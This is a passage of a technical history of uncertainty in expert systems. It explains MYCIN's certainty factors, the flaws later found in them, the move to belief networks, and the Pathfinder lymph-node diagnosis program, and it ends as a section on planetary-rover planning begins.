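MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and later about 500. One rule concluded with a strength of 0.7 that an organism was a streptococcus if it stained Gram-positive (kept a violet dye), was round, and grew in chains. To identify an organism, the program looked up the rules that could identify it and checked their premises. If it had no data on a premise, it looked for other rules that could establish the premise, or prompted the doctor for the answer. It then ranked the candidate organisms by strength of belief, cut the list at the largest gap, and looked for drugs that would treat everything above the gap.

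*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that MYCIN's medical experts used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to" to describe what a finding meant. An earlier Stanford program, DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules, had managed with rules that allowed no uncertainty. MYCIN's builders kept the form of these rules and extended it. MYCIN recorded each fact as an attribute, an object and a value, for example that the identity of organism 1 is streptococcus. The builders added a fourth entry for the strength of belief in the fact.

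MYCIN's developers first meant the number attached to each rule to be a probability, and they took Bayes' theorem as their model for combining evidence, as most medical diagnosis programs did. But Bayes' theorem requires the prior probability of each disease and the probability of the findings given each disease. Twenty findings that can each be present or absent have more than a million combinations, and each combination requires a probability for every disease. Designers usually reduced the number of probabilities by assuming that the findings were independent given the disease and that the patient had exactly one of the listed diseases. Heckerman writes in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that MYCIN's alternative was meant to avoid these assumptions, which were often inaccurate.

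The experts also objected to what a probability implied. One of them accepted that the three findings supported streptococcus to a degree of 0.7, but not that they supported some other organism to a degree of 0.3, because he thought they were no evidence for another organism. Probability theory can accommodate this. If streptococcus had a probability of 0.1 before the findings and 0.7 afterwards, then the probability of some other organism fell from 0.9 to 0.3, so the findings counted against it. The expert was thinking about how much the findings had changed his belief, while a probability measures the belief that results. The shortage of data was a better reason than this objection to look for an alternative to probability.

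### What a certainty factor measured

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan published their alternative in 1975. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who was on Shortliffe's thesis committee, had pressed him to relate the numbers to probability, and they did so with two quantities. If evidence *e* makes a hypothesis *h* more probable, the *measure of belief* is the fraction of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

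MB = (P(*h* given *e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*)).

If the evidence makes the hypothesis less probable, the *measure of disbelief* is the fraction of its probability that the evidence takes away:

MD = (P(*h*) − P(*h* given *e*)) / P(*h*).

The *certainty factor* is CF = MB − MD, which ranges from −1 to 1. For a single piece of evidence, either MB or MD is always 0. If a finding raises the probability of an infection from 20% to 60%, that is half of the possible 80-point increase, so its certainty factor is 0.5. If it instead lowers the probability from 20% to 5%, its certainty factor is −0.75.

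In practice, the builders got each factor by asking an expert how much more strongly they believed the conclusion after learning that the premises were true, instead of calculating it this way. When the prior probability is small, the certainty factor is close to the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, which caused some confusion between the two. The builders defended ignoring priors by arguing that with many possible organisms, each one has a small prior. But MYCIN used the same factors for yes-or-no questions, where one of the answers must have a prior of at least 0.5. For an answer with a prior of 0.5, a factor of 0.7 means a probability of 0.85.

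Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that ranking hypotheses by certainty factor can put a less probable one first. Suppose a patient can have two diseases at once, and some evidence raises the probability of the first from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of the second from 0.2 to 0.8. The first disease is still more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.5, while the second's is 0.75. This cannot happen if all the priors are equal. MYCIN also had some protection because it treated a group of leading organisms instead of choosing one.

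### Combining the factors

A rule's premises could also be uncertain. MYCIN took the lowest of the premises' certainty factors and multiplied it by the rule's own factor. If the three premises of the streptococcus rule had certainty factors of 1, 0.9 and 0.6, the rule supported streptococcus with a certainty factor of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them into *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so each rule reduced the remaining doubt by a fraction equal to its factor. Two rules of 0.5 gave 0.75. Because the result can only rise towards 1, many weak rules add up to a strong conclusion. Ten rules of 0.1 give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, and 22 give about 0.9. The builders considered ways to slow this accumulation for other applications but did not adopt any, because the problem never became serious in MYCIN.

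This formula is right only if the pieces of evidence are suitably independent. Suppose two rules, each with a factor of 0.6, rest on the same observation, for example because one uses a laboratory report and the other uses a doctor's note that repeats it. The program still combines them into 0.84, although the correct answer is 0.6. A similar error occurs when an expert wants a single rule for "at least one of these three signs", because MYCIN's format required a separate rule for each sign. If the expert would have given the single rule a factor of 0.5 and gives each separate rule 0.5 too, a patient with all three signs gets 0.875 instead of 0.5.

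The builders knew about this danger, but they also wanted overlapping rules, so that if a doctor lacked a test result that one line of reasoning needed, another could still reach the same conclusion. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, they acknowledge that nothing in the program stopped it from using dependent information several times. They asked rule writers to put related findings into one rule where possible, and to adjust the factors of rules that overlapped. They described this solution as "pragmatic, and not entirely satisfactory". An adjusted factor is right only for the combinations of findings the writer considered, and separate rules cannot express some dependencies, whatever their factors.

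The combining function also had a fault when evidence conflicted. MYCIN originally computed separate totals for the evidence supporting a hypothesis and the evidence against it, then subtracted the second from the first. If eight or nine rules supported an organism, with factors between 0.4 and 0.8, the total in favour might come to 0.999. A single contrary rule of 0.8 would then reduce the certainty factor to 0.199, just under the 0.2 cut-off below which MYCIN treated a conclusion as unknown. One such finding could therefore cancel any number of supporting ones.

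Bill van Melle, a member of the group, changed the function, and the new version came into use in about 1977. For factors of opposite sign, it divides their sum by one minus the smaller of their absolute values:

(*x* + *y*) / (1 − min(|*x*|, |*y*|)).

The same evidence now gives 0.199/0.2, or just over 0.99. The change matters less when the evidence is closely balanced. Factors of 0.55 and −0.5, which previously combined to 0.05, now give about 0.1.

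Heckerman proved in 1986 that the repaired function agrees exactly with Bayes' theorem if the factors are given a different meaning. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence, *L*, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by this ratio, and ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply. Heckerman translates *L* into a certainty factor of (*L* − 1)/*L* if *L* is 1 or more, and *L* − 1 if it is less than 1. In the example of conflicting evidence, 0.999 corresponds to a ratio of 1,000 and −0.8 to a ratio of 0.2. Their product is 200, which translates back into 0.995, the same value the repaired function gives.

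So van Melle's repair, which he made because the old results were counterintuitive, brought the program closer to probability theory. This fits Cox's theorem, which leaves few other ways for numerical beliefs to combine sensibly. But Heckerman's translation also shows how unclear the numbers were. If an organism has a prior probability of 1% and the evidence for it has a combined certainty factor of 0.65, its probability is now about 65% by the 1975 definition and about 2.8% by Heckerman's. That difference could change a doctor's decision about whether to give a toxic drug. The builders asked their experts how much more strongly they believed the conclusion, and the answers do not settle which definition an expert meant.

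### Adams's analysis

Adams reached a similar conclusion about the original model ten years earlier. He used ordinary probability theory and an assumption of independence to derive MYCIN's formula for combining supporting evidence. The assumption was stronger than it looked, because findings had to be independent both among patients with the disease and in the population as a whole.

For example, suppose a disease has a prior probability of 1/11, and a finding has a measure of belief of 0.7. The finding raises the probability to 8/11, which is eight times the prior. Under Adams's assumptions, the multipliers from different findings are multiplied together. A second finding can therefore raise the probability by a factor of at most 11/8, since a larger factor would push the probability above 1. This limits the second finding's measure of belief to 0.0375. If an expert also gave the second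 finding 0.7, the implied probability would be 64/11, or nearly 6. MYCIN would not have reported a problem, because its combining function would have returned 0.91.

Experts could not see this restriction in the rule format. They could assign factors one at a time that each looked reasonable but were impossible as a set. In an extreme case, if everyone with a certain finding has the disease, no other finding independent of that finding can be evidence about the disease.

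Adams concluded that Shortliffe and Buchanan had set out to replace probability theory but had largely reproduced it, with its assumptions hidden. He partly defended them, because he accepted that MYCIN worked well and thought its success was what ultimately counted. He suggested that it avoided trouble because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. Shortliffe had independently noted several of the same problems in an internal memo of January 1976, which outlined five alternative models and favoured one that used prior probabilities. The group never implemented that model, partly for lack of time but largely because MYCIN was already performing well.

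### The dispute over small factors

In February 1976, the group argued by e-mail over whether one could assign a factor to a rule without thinking about the other rules. Victor Yu, a doctor who was writing the meningitis rules, had given many of them factors of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15. Each was below the cut-off of 0.2 and so too weak to count alone, but Yu intended them to accumulate. Two rules of 0.1 combine to 0.19, which is still too low, but a third raises the total to 0.27. According to Carli Scott, who summarised the discussion, doctors worked this way, collecting small pieces of clinical evidence and then deciding whether the total justified treating for an organism.

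Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that nobody could assign such weights independently of context. Several weak findings might together pass the cut-off even though a doctor would find the combination baffling and want to know how it had come about. Jan Aikins worried that a doctor in Boston could not add a rule without upsetting Yu's system, and that precise factors would invite disagreement from experts elsewhere. Yu replied that they were dealing with human lives, and that if another doctor had data against their factors, they had better know about it. When Aikins suggested that the effort would be better spent on adding medical knowledge, he referred to the biblical parable of the house built on sand.

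Clancey then tested the combining function in a memo about deciding whether to carry an umbrella. His three rules about rain gave a factor of 0.1 to a forecast with a 20% chance of rain, 0.1 to many clouds, and −0.9 to summer. For a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the function then in use gave −0.71, or strong disbelief in rain. Clancey's own judgement was 0.5. He gave clouds and a forecast of rain far more weight in summer, when he expected neither, than in winter, when both were common, so no single factor for clouds could be right in both seasons. The 1977 repair makes the answer slightly worse, at about −0.88.

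In the memo, rules are *modular* if each can stand alone. This requires that, for every set of rules that can apply together, the combined factor equals the one the expert would give to a single rule containing all their premises. Clancey came to think that small factors were not the real problem, since a rule with a factor of 0.8 could fail this test just as easily. He wrote that he had wrongly assumed a rule must be modular because it "looks like a discrete object".

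His remedy was to write joint rules for findings that interact, such as clouds in summer. This works for a few findings, but ten findings can occur in 1,023 combinations, and testing them all would lose the convenience that had attracted the builders to separate rules. Yu had kept his premises apart because he believed they were independent and because he wanted to cover unusual cases. His method was sound if they were independent, and he had at least given other doctors a consistent scale to follow.

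### Probability, doubt and danger in one number

These faults affect how well a certainty factor represents the evidence. A worse problem for planning is that most factors mixed probability with costs and benefits, as MYCIN's builders acknowledge. They give the example of a rule that suggests treating a burned patient for *Pseudomonas* but omits several other bacteria that can infect burns. *Pseudomonas* gets extra weight because it often kills and because most common antibiotics don't work against it.

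Suppose the true probability of *Pseudomonas* in such a patient is 5%, and an expert gives the rule a certainty factor of 0.4 because the infection is dangerous. Missing the infection has a loss of 100, and the drug usually has a loss of 2 from side effects. Leaving the patient untreated has an expected loss of 5, so the doctor should give the drug. If the patient has damaged kidneys, however, the drug might have a loss of 10, and the doctor should withhold it. A planner that treated the 0.4 as a probability would count the danger twice, once in the 0.4 and again in the loss of 100. It would calculate an expected loss of 40 from not treating and give the drug to both patients.

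The planner would also misjudge the value of a test. For the patient with healthy kidneys, a perfect test would reduce the expected loss from 2 to 0.1, because the doctor would give the drug only in the 5% of cases that needed it, so the test is worth 1.9. With 0.4 in place of 5%, the planner would value it at only 1.2. An engineer could not correct this by recalibrating the factors as a group, because two rules with a factor of 0.4 might reflect danger to quite different degrees.

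A factor could also include the expert's doubt about the rule itself, or how "flaky" it was, in the builders' word. A factor of 0.2 might mean that the expert was sure the finding made the disease slightly more likely, or that the expert thought there was some association but was only 20% certain of it. Ten independent findings of the first sort would be strong evidence. But if ten rules all depended on the same doubtful theory, the expert's doubt would remain however many of them applied. MYCIN would combine the factors in the same way in both cases.

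MYCIN's builders later decided that certainty factors were better understood as "measures of importance" than as probabilities or strengths of belief. They said their attempt to justify the factors with probability theory was flawed. They agreed that keeping probabilities and utilities separate would have made sense in theory, but they could not get enough separate numbers because their experts were unwilling or unable to be so precise. This is a serious defence, because doctors cannot use a program that requires numbers nobody can supply.

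It is less convincing for the few decisions that matter most. In *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics*, Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1986) analysed one of MYCIN's rules with decision theory, using a program that automated the calculations and graphs. They argued that this could help expert systems justify their recommendations. A designer could analyse the rules about dangerous organisms in the same way and leave the rest as rough judgements.

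### How much the numbers mattered

MYCIN still gave good advice. In an evaluation that Yu and colleagues published in 1979, eight specialists assessed treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing who had prescribed them. They judged 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, and none of the five Stanford faculty members in the comparison scored higher than 62.5%. The builders also intended to test the program on hospital wards but never did.

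In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper used the same ten cases to test how much MYCIN's advice depended on the exact factors. They rounded every rule's factor to a coarser scale and ran the cases again. Five intervals between 0 and 1, for instance, left only 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 as positive factors, and two intervals left only 0.5 and 1. They rounded negative factors the same way.

| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases in which the list of organisms changed | Cases in which the therapy changed |
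|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

The most striking result came from using two intervals, which rounded a factor of 0.2 to no evidence and a factor of 0.8 to certainty. The list of organisms changed in nine of the ten cases, but the patient would still have received the same drugs in seven of the ten. The results for ten and five intervals are less impressive than they look, because both scales leave 0.8 and 0.2 unchanged, and these were the most common factors in MYCIN apart from those in rules that concluded with certainty.

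The experiment also bears on Yu's disagreement with Clancey, in which Yu insisted that the meningitis rules were sensitive to their certainty factors. A scale with four intervals rounds both 0.05 and 0.1 to 0, but it changed the therapy in only one of the ten cases. Yu's fine distinctions probably made little difference to the treatment of these patients, though ten cases are too few to rule out an occasional important difference.

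The builders attribute the stability to the arrangement of the rules and the nature of the drugs. Chains of inference were short, and premises often passed on a certainty of 1, so errors had little chance to grow through multiplication. A single rule often settled a conclusion, so MYCIN didn't need the combining function in those cases. And one drug works against many organisms, so the program could misidentify the organism and still recommend the right treatment. In the terms of the bridge example, one action remained the best over a wide range of probabilities.

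Rounding is a mild test in that it raises some factors and lowers others, so its errors partly cancel out, whereas counting the same evidence twice always pushes belief in the same direction. Clancey and Cooper also left judgments about harm inside the factors, so their experiment could not show what would happen to a patient for whom the usual drug was especially dangerous. MYCIN also benefited from antibiotics that each work against many organisms, and the designer of another system cannot count on a similar advantage. Adams expected the model to do much worse in many other fields, and MYCIN's builders agreed that there would have been reason to doubt its choice if it had needed to name a single best diagnosis.

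## From rules to belief networks: which dependencies the numbers could not express

Clancey had found that his rules about rain could not each stand alone. In *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), Heckerman and Horvitz argued that the same is true of uncertain rules in general. This mattered well beyond MYCIN because, according to Heckerman, certainty factors had by then become the standard way to manage uncertainty in rule-based systems.

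Heckerman and Horvitz start from rules that hold with certainty. If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, and nothing else one learns about the lines will change that. Such a rule is modular, and the format of early expert systems suited it. When designers attached a number to each rule, they kept this format and its assumption that a rule has the same force whatever else is known. But when evidence only makes a hypothesis more likely, how much more likely usually depends on what one already knows. Heckerman and Horvitz concluded that designers were forcing non-modular knowledge into a format made for modular knowledge.

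*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a companion paper by Heckerman and Horvitz, distinguishes syntactic from semantic modularity. Rules are syntactically modular if a programmer can add or delete one without rewriting the others, and semantically modular if the others also remain correct. Rules that hold with certainty have both properties, but uncertain rules usually have only the first. The program will therefore keep running after someone adds an uncertain rule, even if that rule makes some of the old numbers wrong.

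### Three jars

Suppose a player receives one of three opaque jars at random. One holds one white and one black jelly bean, another holds two white beans, and the third holds two black ones. The player draws a bean, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each jar by the chance of drawing the observed colour from it, then divides by the total. If the first bean is black, the mixed jar gets 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, the white jar 0, and the black jar 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. Dividing by the total, 1/2, leaves the mixed jar's probability at 1/3 and raises the black jar's to 2/3. Each further draw updates the probabilities in the same way.

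| Jar | Before any draw | After black | After black, black | After white | After white, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One white, one black | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two white | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Two black | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 0 | 0 |

The rule "if the bean is black, then it is the mixed jar" needs three different certainty factors, but the format allows only one per rule. On the first draw the factor should be 0, because a black bean does not change belief in the mixed jar. After a white bean it should be 1, because only the mixed jar can produce both colours. After a black bean it should be negative, at −0.5 if one translates likelihood ratios into certainty factors as Heckerman does. The combining function cannot fix this. A first white bean also leaves the probability of the mixed jar at 1/3, so the rule for white has a factor of 0 too. After one bean of each colour,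 MYCIN would therefore combine 0 and 0 into 0, although the jar is certainly the mixed one.

The problem arises because there are more than two jars. "Not the mixed jar" covers both the white jar and the black jar. Before any draw, the chance of a black bean from a jar that is not the mixed one is 1/2, but after a white bean it is 0, because only the white jar is left. With two jars, "not the first jar" just means the second, so the problem does not occur. Heckerman and Horvitz cite Johnson's general result that if exactly one of three or more hypotheses is true, separate rules of this kind cannot consistently combine two or more pieces of evidence about any of them. Most medical diagnosis involves more than two possible diseases.

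One can still force the example into rules. Heckerman and Horvitz give six for the mixed jar, such as "if the first draw was white and the current draw is black, then 1". These work because drawing one bean of each colour shows that the jar is the mixed one. If every jar has an extra white bean and an extra black bean, no draw rules out any jar, and the correct factor for each draw depends on how many more white beans than black ones have already been drawn. A rule base for *N* draws then needs more than *N* rules.

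### The burglar alarm

In the other example, which Heckerman and Horvitz took from Jin Kim and Judea Pearl, a neighbour phones Mr Holmes to tell him that his burglar alarm is ringing. Before he sets off for home, Holmes remembers that an earthquake triggered the alarm last time, and on the drive he hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake.

The alarm would be strong evidence of a burglary if Holmes hadn't heard the radio report, but the report makes it much weaker evidence because the earthquake is enough to explain the noise. This effect is called *explaining away*. The rule "if alarm, then burglary" therefore needs one number for when Holmes has heard the report and another for when he hasn't. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent until Holmes knows that the alarm has rung, at which point evidence for one becomes indirect evidence against the other.

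A rule writer can patch this by writing a rule for each combination of observations. In Heckerman and Horvitz's version, a phone call supports burglary to a degree of 0.8 without a radio report, but only 0.1 with one. Two more rules cover the cases without a phone call. Four rules are tolerable, but suppose the broadcast is garbled and Holmes has to infer the earthquake from many small clues. Each clue may be present or absent, so *n* clues have 2ⁿ combinations. Ten clues have 1,024 combinations, and each combination can occur with or without the phone call, so the rule writer needs 2,048 rules about burglary.

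The same pattern occurs in medicine, where a modular rule can move belief in the wrong direction. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, consider a rule that peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, supports appendicitis to a degree of 0.7. Vaginal bleeding suggests a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, which can also cause peritonitis. The bleeding therefore makes peritonitis more likely and appendicitis less likely, but the rule raises belief in appendicitis whenever belief in peritonitis rises.

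### How a belief network represents them

A belief network has two levels. The upper level is a graph in which each node is an uncertain variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second may depend on the value of the first, called its *parent*. The arrows cannot form a loop. The lower level has a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

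For the jars, the graph has an arrow from "identity of the jar" to "colour drawn". The three jars are values of one variable instead of three separate hypotheses, so their probabilities always add up to 1. The table for colour gives a black bean a probability of 1/2, 0 or 1, depending on the jar. These numbers never need to change, because once the jar is known, the colour of a draw doesn't depend on earlier draws.

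In Mr Holmes's network, arrows run from burglary and earthquake to alarm, from alarm to phone call, and from earthquake to radio report. The absence of an arrow from burglary to phone call means that a burglary affects the call only by setting off the alarm. An expert who suspected that the neighbour was the burglar would add that arrow.

Suppose the chance of a burglary that evening is 1%, and the chance of an earthquake is also 1%. The alarm rings with a probability of 0.9 if there is only a burglary, 0.5 if there is only an earthquake, 0.95 if there are both, and 0 if there is neither. Assume too that the neighbour and the radio are always right. The possible explanations of the alarm then have these probabilities:

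- burglary alone: 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.00891
- earthquake alone: 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00495
- both: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.000095

Burglary accounts for 0.009005 of the total of 0.013955, so its probability after the phone call is about 65%. The radio report rules out "burglary alone", which lowers the probability of a burglary to 0.000095/0.005045, or about 1.9%. This drop follows from the table for the alarm, so nobody had to write a rule about radio reports and burglaries.

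In general, the probability of any complete assignment of values is the product of one entry from each table:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = Π P(*x*ᵢ given the values of its parents).

Holmes's five yes-or-no variables have 32 combinations, so without the graph he would need 31 separate probabilities. The network needs ten: one each for burglary and earthquake, four for the alarm, and two each for the phone call and the radio report.

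The product formula also makes the network easier to change. Suppose Holmes realises that it is the first of April and he played a trick on this neighbour a year ago. He adds a variable for an April fool's joke, with an arrow to phone call, and reassesses the table for phone calls. The other tables stay the same. In the rule-based patch, the new variable doubles the number of rules. Heckerman and Horvitz call this property a weaker, *local* form of modularity, because the expert decides what each variable depends on instead of accepting one independence assumption for the whole system.

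Networks also let experts describe a relationship in either direction. MYCIN's rules had to run from evidence to hypothesis because the program used them that way. Heckerman and colleagues cite psychological research that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause. How often a disease produces a fever is fairly stable, whereas the chance that a feverish patient has the disease also depends on how common it and other causes of fever are. In a network, the expert can estimate how often the disease produces a fever, and the chance that a feverish patient has the disease can be calculated with Bayes' theorem.

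Heckerman and Horvitz believed that every method that handled uncertainty by extending rules in small steps had similar limits. They based this on what they knew and did not prove it. Their own patches show that rules can express both examples, though inefficiently. Networks also help most when each variable has few parents, because a variable's table doubles in size with every yes-or-no parent. An alarm with ten possible causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and this growth is as bad as that of the patched rules.

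### When certainty factors agree with probability

Some sets of rules do not need to become networks. In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (1985) worked out when certainty factors are consistent with probability. He began by showing that Shortliffe and Buchanan's original 1975 definition did not fit the way MYCIN combined the factors. For example, a hypothesis might have a probability of 0.4, with one finding that has a factor of 0.7 and another that has a factor of −0.5. Under the 1975 definition, the first finding removes 70% of the remaining doubt, which raises the probability to 0.82, and the second halves it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. MYCIN's combining function correctly gave the same result whichever finding the doctor reported first.

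Heckerman therefore dropped the definition and kept the properties that MYCIN's builders had wanted, such as independence of order. He proved that any quantity with these properties must be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio, and that two conditions must hold:

- *Conditional independence*: if one knows whether the hypothesis is true, learning one piece of evidence does not change the probability of another. This must hold both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.
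- *Tree structure*: the rules may bring several pieces of evidence together on one hypothesis, but they may not branch out from one piece of evidence to several hypotheses and so form a more tangled network.

The jar example violates the first condition because the colours of two draws are not independent given that the jar is not the mixed one. The alarm example violates the second because the alarm is evidence for both burglary and earthquake. Heckerman emphasised that real applications rarely meet the conditions.

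His workshop text, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, describes another gap, in how MYCIN chained rules. Suppose extroverts are more likely to do social work, with a factor of 0.4, and other people are less likely to, with a factor of −0.4. If a fondness for solitary hiking is evidence against being an extrovert, with a factor of −0.5, it should also be evidence against doing social work. MYCIN's formula gives 0, because a rule had no effect when the evidence was against its premise. Heckerman's alternative gives −0.2, but it needs a second number on each rule for when the premise is false.

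Shortliffe later reviewed the model he had invented. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman conclude that belief networks overcome many of the model's limitations and are a promising way to build expert systems.

### The same formula in belief networks

Certainty factors have a partial defence in a formula that belief networks themselves use. In the alarm example, a burglary alone set off the alarm with a probability of 0.9 and an earthquake alone with a probability of 0.5. If each cause has its own independent chance of working, the alarm stays silent only when both fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. So it rings with a probability of 0.95. For any two such causes, the probability of the effect is

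1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

This is the *noisy-OR* model, and its formula is the one MYCIN used to combine two positive factors. In *Certainty-factor-like structures in Bayesian belief networks*, Lucas argues that structures like certainty factors survive in belief networks as assumptions about independent causes, and he rejects the common view that certainty factors are only of historical interest. He is right that the formula survives, but it predates MYCIN. *Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference* traces the noisy-OR to work by I. J. Good in 1961, fourteen years before Shortliffe and Buchanan's paper.

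The noisy-OR solves much of the problem of large tables. An effect with *n* yes-or-no causes needs *n* numbers instead of 2ⁿ, so the alarm with ten causes needs ten probabilities instead of 1,024. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* describes an extended version for variables with more than two values, which reduced one table from 54 numbers to 10. It also recommends adding a base rate for causes that the network leaves out, since alarms sometimes ring for no known reason.

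*Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* states two conditions for using the model. Each cause must be able to produce the effect by itself with some probability, and that probability must not depend on which other causes are present. Two drugs that are harmful only in combination do not meet the first condition. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), which uses noisy-OR to relate risk factors to diseases and diseases to symptoms, suggests treating such a pair as a single risk factor.

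So the formula is correct for combining causes to predict an effect. MYCIN mostly used it in the other direction, to combine findings into belief in the organism that caused them. A noisy-OR network predicts the alarm from burglary and earthquake, then uses Bayes' theorem to reason back from the alarm, and this second step produces explaining away. A MYCIN rule from burns to *Pseudomonas*, however, runs from a risk factor to an infection. Lucas's defence works for rules like that, provided the numbers are probabilities and not a mixture of probability and danger.

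### Pathfinder

Heckerman, Horvitz and their colleagues at Stanford and the University of Southern California tried several of these methods on one medical problem. Their program, Pathfinder, helped pathologists identify diseases from sections of lymph node under a microscope. It eventually covered more than 60 diseases and more than 130 features. General pathologists find these diseases hard to identify. In one analysis of almost 9,000 malignant lymphomas, specialists changed as many as 65% of the general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases.

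The first version, in 1983 or soon after, used logical rules without numbers and ignored uncertainty. It followed a fixed path through its rules, so it asked questions that could not help distinguish the remaining diseases. The group next considered fuzzy logic but found that pathologists did not agree on what the vague terms meant. One expert called a certain type of cell "rare" if a four-square-centimetre section contained one to five of them, while another used the word for one to ten. The group instead asked four experts to agree on exact definitions.

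They then built a version on a simplified form of Dempster–Shafer theory. Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist who supplied the program's knowledge, was satisfied with it. Later they replaced the method with Bayes' theorem without telling him. After a few cases he asked what they had done to the program and told them it was fantastic.

Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, first presented in 1988, tested this impression formally. All three methods in the study started from the same probabilities, which Nathwani had assessed:

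- *Simple Bayes* assumed that features were independent of one another given the disease.
- *Odds-likelihood* considered each disease separately against its absence, multiplied the likelihood ratios, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. By Heckerman's translation, the multiplication is MYCIN's repaired combining function.
- *Naive Dempster–Shafer* took the probability of the disease given each single finding and combined these probabilities with *x* + *y* − *xy*.

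Heckerman drew 26 cases at random, each with a different diagnosis, from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A trainee examined the slides and recorded the features. Nathwani saw only these features and gave his own probabilities for the diseases. He then rated the three methods' answers, shown side by side in random order, from 0 to 10 for how well they matched his beliefs. Heckerman dropped two cases in which Nathwani found the features confusing and two of the methods gave every disease a probability of zero.

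He also measured how much the errors would harm a patient. Nathwani imagined having each disease and receiving each wrong diagnosis, and stated how great a risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to escape the situation. The unit was the *micromort*, a one-in-a-million chance of death. The standard for comparison was the diagnosis with the highest expected utility under Nathwani's own final probabilities.

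| Method | Average rating out of 10 | Cases matching the standard diagnosis (of 24) | Average extra loss in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

The last method's extra loss amounts to about a 1% greater risk of death than with either of the others. The method used MYCIN's formula, but its failure is not direct evidence against MYCIN, whose factors were meant to measure changes in belief and could be negative. This method used the probability of the disease itself, so a finding that ruled out a disease contributed 0 and left its score unchanged. It also counted the prior again with each finding. Ten findings that have no bearing on a disease with a prior of 0.1 would raise its score to about 0.65, just as ten rules of 0.1 did in MYCIN.

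The comparison between simple Bayes and odds-likelihood is a better test of the modularity argument. If three equally likely diseases produce a certain kind of finding with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, then after 20 independent findings of this kind, Bayes' theorem gives the first disease a probability of about 99.7%. Odds-likelihood instead compares each disease with the average of the other two. The first two diseases each produce the finding more often than that average, so both approach certainty, and rescaling gives them about 51% and 49%. This is the problem of the three jars in a medical setting. Heckerman found the corresponding pattern in his data, where the odds-likelihood answers were more spread out in all but one case.

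Nathwani noticed the difference between the two methods, but their estimated harm in micromorts was exactly the same. The statistical evidence for the difference in ratings was also modest (a significance level of 0.07). Choosing the diagnosis by expected utility instead of taking the most probable disease saved only another 20 micromorts. In 20 of the 24 cases, at least 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so an exact distribution could do little to improve the decision. Heckerman warned against extending the results to other fields. The ratings also came from only one expert, who was judging how well the results agreed with his own opinion.

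None of the three methods was a full belief network. The group had merged the most obviously related features, such as the size and distribution of dead tissue, but simple Bayes still treated the rest as independent. Nathwani preferred odds-likelihood in five of the 24 cases, apparently because simple Bayes had counted related features more than once and become overconfident. Odds-likelihood seems to have made the same error, but its tendency to spread out its answers partly cancelled the effect.

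Representing the remaining dependencies took much longer. Heckerman and colleagues spent three years developing graphical methods to do it. Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* describes these methods as extensions of belief networks that make very large numbers of probabilities easier to assess. In a formal evaluation, the new version was at least as accurate as Nathwani.

Pathfinder also used its probabilities to recommend which feature a pathologist should look at next. It calculated the value of information for each unobserved feature, subtracted the cost of observing it, and chose the feature with the highest result. Because *n* features allow more than 2ⁿ strategies, it considered them one at a time and could miss two features that were useful only together. The group let the program recommend observations but not diagnoses. An informal test showed that the recommended observations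 barely changed with a patient's preferences, while the best diagnosis could change substantially. A patient with a 90% chance of mononucleosis and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease might reasonably choose either harsh treatment or waiting. Pathfinder could leave that choice open because, unlike MYCIN's factors, it stored probabilities and utilities separately.

The final network contained more than 14,000 probabilities, some around one in a million. Measuring them all by experiment would have taken too much time and money, so the group asked Nathwani for most of them.

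## Pollock's planetary rover: planning when the probabilities are missing

Pathfinder's designers could get 14,000 probabilities from a pathologist who specialised in the relevant diseases. Nobody has comparable experience of an unexplored planet. AI researchers doubted early on that a system could get all the probabilities it needed even in familiar surroundings.

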